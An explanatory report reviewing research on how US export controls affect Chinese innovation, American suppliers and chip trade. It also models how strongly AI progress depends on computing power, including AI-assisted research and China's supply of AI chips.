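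The percentages are rough. Patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 percent and all other patents by 41.6 percent, yet the estimated rise in total patents is smaller than both, which is impossible for a true total. This is probably because many firms filed no patents, and the percentages depend on how the statistical method treats the zeros. Simpler measures also rose, though less dramatically. The share of firms doing any research rose by 3.6 percentage points, and the share applying for any patent by 2.8 points. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the increase in patents remained clear, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

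The study also looked at Chinese companies that supplied the affected importers with the same kinds of goods. Their patents on controlled technologies rose by 0.07 per supplier a year, more than quadrupling from an implied base of only about 0.02. The tax records that identify suppliers begin only in 2014, so the study assumed that the same companies had been suppliers since 2000. This could exaggerate the effect, because a company that invented a good substitute after 2007 was more likely to be supplying these importers by 2014.

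### A blacklist of companies

The US Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that companies may not supply with American goods or technology without a licence. Officials refuse these licences by default for most Chinese firms on the list. Before 2018, the department never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year, but since then it has added an average of about 140 a year.

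*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compares Chinese firms added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent histories. Listing reduced a firm's patents by 9.9 percent, or by 14.0 percent when highly cited patents were given more weight. The entire fall came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States, and their later patents had fewer American co-inventors. Firms without such partners did not patent less after listing, and by some measures they patented more.

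*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) followed companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022 and found no significant change in research spending after a company was placed on an export control list. Several earlier studies had reported that companies became more research-intensive after being placed on such a list, but most of them measured research as a share of assets. Hayakawa and Yang found that assets fell by about 6 percent in the first year. If a company's assets shrink from 100 million to 94 million yuan while its research spending stays at 5 million, its research intensity rises from 5 to 5.3 percent. The fall in assets is uncertain, because it was not significant under a second statistical method.

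*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports much larger business losses. Over five years, listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. Solvency did not change measurably, so firms seem to have shrunk rather than collapsed. However, the study had enough data on only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms. It required at least three years of accounts after listing, so it leaves out any firm that closed quickly and provides little evidence of how many did.

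Given these losses, the modest effects on innovation are surprising. If research followed revenue with an elasticity of 0.5, a 58 percent fall in revenue would reduce research by 35 percent. The studies cover different firms and years, which could explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that many listed firms protected their research with outside money.

### Why the results conflict

A control on goods affects every Chinese buyer, so a domestic company that develops a substitute can sell it across the country. Blacklisting one company creates a much smaller market for substitutes, because its unlisted rivals can still buy American products. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues found more invention after the 2007 rule than Cao and colleagues found at blacklisted firms. It cannot be the full explanation, because Albertson and colleagues list several studies in which firms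 on the same Entity List increased their research intensity or patents.

The loss of American collaborators explains more of the fall in patenting. A Chinese engineer can take apart an imported machine or look for another supplier, but cannot easily replace an American colleague's experience. Cao and colleagues found that patenting by Chinese firms was more closely linked to work with American inventors than to work with Europeans or other Asians. After firms were listed, they worked more with inventors from advanced Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea, but their patenting still fell. The firms with the most earlier patents lost less, perhaps because they had more knowledge of their own to draw on.

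The two studies agree about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that Chinese firms patented slightly more in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, and less in fields that build on sanctioned technology. Controls therefore seem to encourage invention among companies that can supply replacements and discourage it among companies that need the missing technology. As with rare earths, the shortage redirects research, but its effect on the total amount of research is much harder to see.

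State support may hide some of the damage from export controls. Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to blacklisted firms rose by about 23 percent in the year they were blacklisted. The extra money went mainly to firms whose licence applications US officials would normally refuse, whereas firms whose applications were considered case by case stockpiled goods. Predictions about a new control should include such responses, because China would probably respond the same way again. But if a blacklisted company uses subsidies to keep up its research by hiring engineers from other Chinese firms, those firms' research suffers, and these studies miss that loss. In the 2007 study, the increase in innovation came mainly from private firms, so orders to state-owned companies are unlikely to explain it, though subsidies might, since private firms can receive them too.

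Selection is a further problem, because the US government blacklists firms that are technologically important, and such firms might have increased their research faster than others anyway. Hayakawa and Yang found that productive and heavily subsidised firms were more likely to be listed. Matching firms on such traits helps, but it cannot account for classified information or for plans that only the firms and US officials knew about. The 2007 rule allows a better comparison, between the goods it controlled and those the US government had originally meant to control but dropped. But officials decided which goods to drop partly by their military importance, and Chinese planners may have favoured the militarily important ones at the same time.

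All four studies compare Chinese firms with other Chinese firms, so they cannot measure the effect on the country as a whole. After Huawei was added to the list in 2019, other Chinese technology companies had reason to fear they would be next. If they all started developing substitutes, the comparison would miss the increase because it would appear in both groups. The comparison would also miss any loss that both groups shared.

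A country can also patent more without reaching a higher technical level. Suppose a Chinese factory loses access to an American machine and takes six years to develop one that works equally well. The work might produce dozens of patents, but the factory would only have replaced what it lost, while the American machine would have improved in the meantime. Plain copying is an unlikely explanation for the extra patents, because Liu and colleagues found that granted patents rose too, and Chinese law requires a patented invention to be new worldwide. But a new way of avoiding a foreign part can still be worse than the part, and the researchers say they do not know whether the extra invention raised productivity.

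The evidence suggests a modest loss for the blacklisted firms. If their research input fell by as much as their patents, 9.9 percent, they would eventually be delayed by a little over two and a half years in a field whose research grows by 4 percent a year, or by about two months in a field where research doubles every year. China as a whole would lose less if unlisted firms took over some of the work.

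### Buying from someone else

A control does less harm if the target can buy similar goods from another country, a problem known as leakage. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) measured leakage for four rounds of US controls on semiconductor technology between June 2020 and November 2023. They used monthly exports of 32 products from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies. They compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and with exports of uncontrolled chip-related products to China, an extension of difference-in-differences.

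US chip exports to China fell by about 21 percent, though the margin of error just reaches zero. The other economies' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the EU, 94 percent for Singapore and 65 percent for Japan. Taiwan was the exception, with its equipment exports to China falling by 38 percent and its chip exports by 26 percent, probably because its chipmakers depend heavily on American customers and technology.

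The 66 percent increase in other countries' exports reflects more than leakage. US equipment exports did not fall significantly, so the other countries were not just replacing lost American sales. China was building many new chip factories under long-standing state programmes, and its companies also hurried to buy equipment before the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023. The method attributes this extra demand to the US controls if it was stronger for the controlled types of equipment than for others. With a stricter adjustment for demand, the increase shrinks to about 37 percent.

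Trade figures also do not separate advanced machines from older ones in the same customs category. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips. Chinese customers who could not get its most advanced models reportedly bought more of the older ones they were still allowed to import. China's share of world chip production rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023, but this does not show how advanced the chips were. The controls clearly did not stop China from expanding its chip industry, though they may have kept it from making the best chips.

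### What tax would have the same effect?

Bonnet and colleagues also convert the loss of US chip exports into an export-tax equivalent, the tax that would have reduced trade by the same amount:

equivalent tax = percentage fall in exports / trade elasticity

The trade elasticity is the percentage by which exports fall when their price rises by 1 percent. The researchers use a typical value of 5, so a 21.6 percent fall in exports corresponds to a tax of 4.3 percent. A second estimate, which covers only the months in which trade took place, is a fall of 36.1 percent, equivalent to a tax of 7.2 percent. Across both estimates, elasticities between 3 and 7 give taxes of 3 to 12 percent. These figures come from dividing the fall in exports by the elasticity, which is inaccurate for changes this large. With a constant elasticity of 5, taxes of 5.0 and 9.4 percent would produce the same falls.

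These export-tax equivalents of 4 to 7 percent are low, but they measure lost trade and are a poor guide to lost innovation. Suppose that advanced chips make up a fifth of US exports in a customs category and that a control stops all sales of them. Exports in the category fall by 20 percent, which the formula converts into a tax of 4 percent. A 4 percent tax would leave every chip available at a slightly higher price, whereas the control bans advanced chips and adds nothing to the price of ordinary ones. If researchers cannot easily do without the banned chips, the ban could hurt them far more than the tax would.

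### The cost to American companies

Export controls also take customers away from the companies whose technology they are meant to protect. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined American firms whose Chinese customers became subject to US export restrictions. The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than overall market movements would have predicted, an average loss in market value of $857 million per supplier and $130 billion in total.

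The $130 billion is investors' estimate, made within days of the announcements, of the profits the suppliers would lose in all future years, and it may include fear of further controls. But the suppliers' accounts also show lower revenue, profits and employment. The suppliers stopped selling to some Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because those customers might have resold the goods to listed firms. Over the next three years, they did not find new customers at home or in friendly countries to make up for the loss. The targeted Chinese firms, by contrast, found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from existing suppliers outside the United States.

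Researchers disagree about whether American companies also cut their research. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, which suggests that firms still expected their investments to pay off. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, directly examined research spending by 30 large chip companies. Those affected by the October 2022 controls spent 68 percent more on research in the following two years than in the two years before, compared with a 27 percent increase at unaffected companies.

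This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the controls, because most of the affected companies supplied the AI boom. Demand for their products soared everywhere, and they might have increased their research even more if they could have sold freely to China. The 2019 restrictions on Huawei are a fairer test because they came before the boom. After those restrictions, research spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies, while patents rose by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at unaffected ones. With so few companies, a moderate loss could easily go undetected. Bonnet and colleagues cite a study by Anwar and co-authors that did find less innovation among US suppliers of targeted Chinese firms.

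Critics of the controls often rely on forecasts. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for the technology policy institute ITIF, estimates that a complete break with China would cost US chip firms about $77 billion in sales in the first year. World chip sales were $631 billion in 2024, and US firms make roughly half of them, so the loss would be about a quarter of their revenue. If the elasticity of research with respect to revenue is 0.5, they would do about 13 percent less research. But the controls so far fall far short of a complete break. In Long's model, most of the lost sales go to firms in other countries, which could then afford more research of their own.

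An article in Lawfare adds that repeatedly tightening and loosening the controls may be worse than keeping them either tight or loose. China would get American technology some of the time, while American firms could never count on Chinese sales when planning their research. This is plausible, since research takes years to pay off, but none of the studies above tests it.

### Restricting science

The US government has also begun to limit the flow of scientific knowledge by restricting exports of research tools and data, cancelling grants that involve foreign partners and tightening visa rules. Some members of Congress want to ban research collaboration with China altogether. Such limits can slow Chinese innovation only if it still depends on American science.

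*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) measured this dependence by finding scientific phrases in Chinese patents that also occur in earlier research papers. It matched 6.4 million patents to 38 million papers from around the world. In the table, a phrase counts as new if it first appeared in a paper within ten years of the patent.

| Scientific phrases in Chinese patents | China, 2000 | China, 2025 | US, 2000 | US, 2025 |
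|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share found in papers from each country | 1 percent | 26 percent | 32 percent | 17 percent |
| Share of new phrases that originated in each country | 7 percent | 46 percent | 21 percent | 12 percent |

China overtook the United States on the first measure in 2021. It is now ahead in AI and semiconductors, while the United States keeps a small lead in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing. Older ideas still come mostly from abroad. In 2025, 41 percent of the older phrases had originated in the United States and only 3 percent in China. But these ideas have been public for more than ten years, so the United States can no longer withhold them.

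The method probably overstates China's independence. As China publishes more papers, a common phrase will appear in more Chinese papers even if the inventor learned the idea from an American paper. Counting phrases also gives every idea the same weight, although a single foreign discovery may be essential to an invention. The results for new phrases are more convincing because they show where an idea first appeared, but they are also based on wording and don't measure how important each idea was.

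Chen and Esposito conclude that restricting access to American science is losing its power to slow China. Cao and colleagues found that losing American co-inventors reduced patenting. The two findings are compatible because anyone can read a published paper, but much of what a colleague knows is never written down. Limits on joint work may therefore still slow some Chinese firms even if limits on published knowledge no longer do. Limits on joint work also affect US firms. Cao and colleagues found that US firms with Chinese co-inventors patented less after the US government sanctioned Chinese firms in their field.

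*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (Esposito, 2026) examines the possible harm to the United States. It traces chains of citations from 360,419 papers funded by the US National Science Foundation to the nearest patent that built on them. The typical chain had three steps and took eight years. American researchers wrote 83 percent of the papers at the start, and Americans filed 62 percent of the patents at the end, but foreign researchers wrote 56 percent of the papers in between.

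Esposito then simulated barriers to science by randomly deleting citations that cross the US border and rerouting each chain along the shortest remaining path to a patent. He measured productivity as the number of chains that end in an American patent per American paper in the chains.

| Share of cross-border citations deleted | Chains ending in a US patent | US innovation productivity |
|---|---|---|
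| 50 percent | Down 11 percent | Down 9 percent |
| 100 percent | Down 16 percent | Down 50 percent |

Much of the 50 percent fall follows from the simulation's design. Without foreign science, Americans would have to write every intermediate paper on the chains that end in a US patent, and they now write 55 percent of those papers. The simulation also assumes that nobody rediscovers a blocked idea or learns of it another way, which overstates the harm from the barriers, but it leaves out foreign research that did not start from an American grant, which understates it. It cuts the United States off from every other country, including allies in Europe, so a ban on collaboration with China alone would remove far fewer links.

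## How strongly does AI progress depend on computing power?

Advanced chips are a main target of American export controls because they supply computing power ("compute"). AI developers spend more of their research money on compute than on salaries, according to estimates cited in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). How much a tax, cap or restriction on chips would slow developers depends on how closely AI progress follows compute.

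### What compute buys

AI developers use compute to train new models, run experiments and serve customers. In training, chips adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. Many experiments are smaller training runs that test whether a new method works. Serving customers means running finished models, which is called inference. Research compute is the compute used for training and experiments.

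Gan (2026) stresses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that all of these uses draw on the same chips. A developer that lost a tenth of its chips could keep its research going by serving fewer customers, but it would lose some of the revenue that pays for its next chips. Developers have little room to do this because their research needs grow so quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

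Developers also learn to get more out of the same compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, informally estimates that improvements after the main training run add another threefold gain. But researchers also need compute to find these improvements, so crediting all of them to ideas would understate the role of compute.

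### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures it mainly on software tasks. In the model, the horizon depends on a product:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling A is as good as doubling C. Algorithms improve according to the ideas production function, with experimental compute as the only research input. On a steady path, A grows l/b times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

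growth of the time horizon = e × (1 + l/b) × g

where e is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, which in this model can only happen if e is constant. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, and halving one halves the other.

Whitfill and colleagues put e at about 0.45 and take l/b to be about 0.95, from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. These values imply that 1 percent more compute eventually lengthens the horizon by about 0.9 percent. If a developer permanently had half as much compute, smaller training runs would shorten the horizon of its next models by 27 percent, and slower algorithmic progress would eventually increase the loss to 46 percent. The delay would equal the time compute takes to double, which is about five months if compute grows fivefold a year and nine months if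 it grows 2.5-fold.

The value of e comes from a small test on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so differences in their performance mostly reflect compute. If e is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups, and 95 percent after a correction for models whose size and amount of training data were out of balance.

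The fit is good, but it covers only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattened slightly at the top, which may mean that each further doubling of compute adds less.

They then forecast progress from OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Extending the old trend gave a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2029, but slower compute growth delayed it to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay was seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has slowed. If the flattening in the test is real, the delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

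This forecast leaves out researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add them, giving staff about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and compute one-third. They assume staff numbers keep growing by 60 percent a year, as OpenAI's had. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent. Adding researchers barely changes the result because compute had grown much faster than staff, and because staff cannot make up for smaller training runs. If compute had been growing only 2.5-fold a year, halving its growth would cut horizon growth by 40 percent.

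### Can researchers replace compute?

The appendix fixes the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

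In the simpler of two specifications, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58. When the price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay, companies use about six times as much compute per researcher, so they spend about three times as much on compute for each dollar of pay. But companies may instead have bought more compute because larger models require more of it to test an idea at close to full scale, which would raise compute per researcher even if prices stayed the same.

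The alternative specification therefore counts the experiments a company can run near the size of its leading models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than pay, because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers could not do without these experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. This elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

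Both estimates are weak. They rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the salaries from sources such as job advertisements. They also had no direct data on experimental compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for experiments as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their calculations that training takes only a tenth of research compute, which would leave nine times as much for experiments as for training. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio was constant. However, assuming a constant ratio keeps the number of near-full-scale experiments fixed in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if that number actually changed.

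At an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, a developer short of chips could hire more people to choose experiments carefully and learn more from small ones. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing. If compute and researchers start with equal weight and the number of researchers stays the same, halving experimental compute reduces research by 27 percent at an elasticity of 2.58 and by 50 percent at zero. Removing 90 percent of experimental compute reduces research by 54 percent at 2.58 and by 90 percent at zero. Even the optimistic estimate implies a large loss from a deep cut, and it leaves out the effect of the smaller training runs that would accompany the cut.

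### An assumed elasticity of one half

Recent models of AI policy often need a single number for how research speed responds to compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), both by the economist Li Gan, use 0.5, which means that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Gan lists the number as an illustrative parameter in one paper and as an assumption in the other. Neither paper estimates it from data, though both report results in months to one decimal place.

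The papers describe the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with compute doubling every six months and research getting faster as models improve. According to Gan's equation, halving research compute slows research by 29 percent at any given level of capability and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. If the full-speed period still lasted 18 months, the delay would be 2.6 months at an elasticity of 0.25 and 5.4 months at an elasticity of 1. The delay roughly doubles across this range of uncertainty about the elasticity, but the rapid growth of compute keeps it short.

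Whether chips keep accumulating matters at least as much. In Gan's model they do, even during a pause in research, so a developer that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it used half again, it would finish only about five months late after a twelve-month pause.

Other models use similar values. Tadepalli gives compute a weight of 0.45 in software progress, following a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues implies about a third. The agreement between these numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, and Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether that assumption is correct.

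### Faster progress while chip sales grow more slowly

The proportional model has already faced a hard test, because the time horizon has begun to double faster. When Whitfill and colleagues wrote in November 2025, it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later used a revised set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period but 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli (2026) uses these figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026.

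The best public models then had a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. At the old pace, the horizon would have reached about seven hours. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours, or one working month, in the second half of 2027, about six years earlier than in the slowdown forecast.

In the proportional model, such a speedup requires compute to grow about 23-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is nearly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. But growth in chip sales has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further more recently, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If research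 compute had followed these sales, the model would have predicted horizon growth to slow by about half.

World chip sales are a poor measure of research compute at the leading developers, which explains part of the conflict. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Five large cloud companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, but this rise in share adds only about 7 percent a year to their growth. A developer can also move chips from serving customers to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how developers divide their compute, but outsiders do not yet have figures from several companies over several years. Still, a 23-fold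 yearly increase in research compute would be far above any of these growth rates.

Chips also take time to affect progress, because companies have to install them, run experiments and train models. The 2023 surge in chip sales may therefore have contributed to progress in 2025. Such a lag could postpone a slowdown, but it can hardly explain why progress accelerated to well above its earlier pace.

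Progress may also have become easier. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the speedup to this, citing reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at a task, as an example. The proportional model can't account for this because it assumes that the rate of algorithmic improvement depends smoothly on past experiments. A burst of easy discoveries could make horizons grow faster for a year or two, until developers use them up.

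The time horizon may also now lengthen more for the same gain in skill. A model that can work reliably for a day and correct its own mistakes may need little more skill to work for a week. In that case e rises with capability, and the same growth in compute produces faster growth in the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues note that the delays they estimate would then be upper bounds. But progress at Anthropic also sped up on a different index, which combines many benchmarks, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration.

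The remaining explanation is that AI models now do much of the research themselves. The published evidence is not enough to divide the speedup precisely among these causes, but it does show that growth in total chip sales predicts AI progress poorly over one or two years. It leaves open how much progress would slow if developers lost access to chips, because no leading American developer has lost that access.

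### When AI does the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, though more code does not necessarily mean better research. The best evidence on progress itself comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

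*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

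If the estimate is right, AI must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better algorithms provide only part of the gain in capability, and training compute provides the rest. For total progress to double without faster growth in training compute, algorithms must therefore improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, research labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

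Davidson sees the speedup as evidence against the strongest claims that compute limits AI research. If compute and researchers were close to perfect complements, more productive researchers would have achieved little without more compute. He adds that such a limit could still appear later, and that some improvements may work only in larger training runs.

Tadepalli's post on Anthropic objects to this reading because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. When AI makes researchers four times as productive, a company has good reason to run four times as many experiments. With weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, research then becomes four times as fast, compared with 2.1 times if compute for experiments stays fixed. By this reasoning, labour accounts for only 55 percent of the speedup that METR attributes to AI.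 That is 44 percent of the whole speedup, and extra experiments account for another 36 percent.

This division assumes that Anthropic could expand its experiments at a constant cost per chip. If the cost rose as chips became scarcer, Anthropic would have expanded its experiments less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach METR's 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. One of the Anthropic researchers he quotes says that ideas and compute limit their work, and that writing code no longer does. If that is right, a limit on research compute would remove much of the gain from AI assistance, because developers could no longer test the extra ideas.

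Abundant AI labour can make a developer more or less vulnerable to a loss of compute, depending on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The table shows the fall in research when compute for experiments halves, with today's research labour and with ten times as much. The calculation again starts from equal weights on compute and labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in research with today's labour | Fall in research with ten times the labour |
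|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.5 | 33 percent | 48 percent |
| 1 | 29 percent | 29 percent |
| 2.58 | 27 percent | 11 percent |

If compute and labour are complements, abundant AI labour makes compute the scarce input, so losing half of the compute slows AI progress more than it would have when labour was scarcer. If they are good substitutes, AI labour makes up for most of the loss.

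The table treats AI labour as separate from compute, but AI researchers also run on chips. A restriction on all of a developer's compute would therefore reduce its AI workforce as well as its experiments, though it would keep its human researchers. If AI did nearly all the research, halving total compute would halve both inputs, and research would fall by about 50 percent at every elasticity in the table.

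Feedback makes the effect on capability larger still. With fewer chips, algorithms improve more slowly, which makes each remaining AI researcher less productive and slows the algorithms further. This can be added to the model by Whitfill and colleagues. Suppose that AI does all the research labour, which has a weight of 0.67, and that its amount is proportional to compute times algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms then grow at

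g_A = (l/b) × g / (1 − 0.67 × l/b)

With l/b at 0.95, algorithms grow 2.6 times as fast as compute, instead of 0.95 times as fast. The elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute rises from about 0.9 to 1.6. If compute grows fivefold a year, the horizon doubles every 3.2 months instead of every 5.8 months.

That is close to what METR now observes, but the match is partly luck, because humans still do some of the research and the formula describes progress only after it has settled into a steady path. The calculation suggests how progress could speed up without faster growth in compute while depending more on compute than before. In this version, permanently halving compute still delays progress by the time compute takes to double, but developers achieve more each month, so the same delay leaves a wider gap in capability.

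The formula breaks down when 0.67 × l/b reaches 1, because feedback is then strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the stock of chips never grows. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models when this could happen, using two conditions. First, AI must take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough that they don't limit progress. Second, AI must become efficient fast enough for a fixed number of chips to do ever more research. Each doubling of cumulative research must at least double that efficiency, because otherwise the next round of progress requires more research than the last one supplied.

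Tadepalli estimates that efficiency rises about 2.1-fold with each doubling of research, barely above the twofold needed for progress to sustain itself. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges, progress sustained itself in 49 percent of cases, though he cautions that this figure is not a probability. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from one input, the speed of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. A self-sustaining acceleration never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

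The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it probably overstates how easily an acceleration could sustain itself. With the values used above, 0.67 × 0.95 is only 0.64, and progress would eventually slow if compute stopped growing.

Cutting compute would slow even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress. If AI did all the research and twice the research brought twice the progress, halving a fixed stock of chips would double the time to every later milestone. A milestone six months away would become twelve months away, and one three years away would become six years away. The same cut would therefore delay a milestone much less if made late in the acceleration than if made early.

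## How far have chip controls held back Chinese AI?

Since October 2022, the US government has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, and Chinese developers have lost part of the access to advanced chips that their American rivals still have. Chinese AI is therefore the closest thing to a real test of how scarce compute affects progress. The test is messy because the rules kept changing, many chips reached China anyway, and Chinese developers could learn from American models.

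### The rules since 2022

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bans exports to China of AI chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, or more so |
| 2023 | The US extends the ban to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had modified for Chinese buyers |
| December 2024 | The US restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
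| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule |
| 8 December 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China |
| 19 November 2026 | The US requires licences for chips in data centres anywhere that supply significant compute to Chinese companies |

The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell to China. McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028. But Beijing had already refused imports of the H20, and it blocked purchases of the H200 as well, so part of China's chip shortage since then has been its own government's choice. McGuire thinks the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

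Chinese companies could not import the best American chips, but until November 2026 they could legally rent them in other countries. BIS (2026), the US agency that runs export controls, says its new rule restricting such rentals is meant to stop companies from getting around the older rules. It applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries from which buyers might divert them to China.

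### How much compute has China obtained?

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same processing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This is about 14 percent of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers have supplied worldwide. Combining ChinaTalk's total with estimates by Epoch AI gives a rough breakdown:

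| Source | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips | About 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips | About 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Chips rented abroad | About 900,000 |

The figure for rented chips is what remains of the 2.8 million after the other chips are subtracted, so it could easily be wrong by half. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the world's 20 million chips are available to rent, which sets only a loose upper limit on how many China rents.

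ChinaTalk separately estimated a similar total by working backwards from how much computing Chinese AI appears to need. The agreement offers only limited support for the total, because ChinaTalk's estimate depends on the share of China's chips assumed to be running at any moment. ChinaTalk uses 20 percent but considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, and each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000.

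The smuggling estimate rests on firmer evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found signs of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations, then allowed for undetected smuggling. Trade records also look suspicious. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

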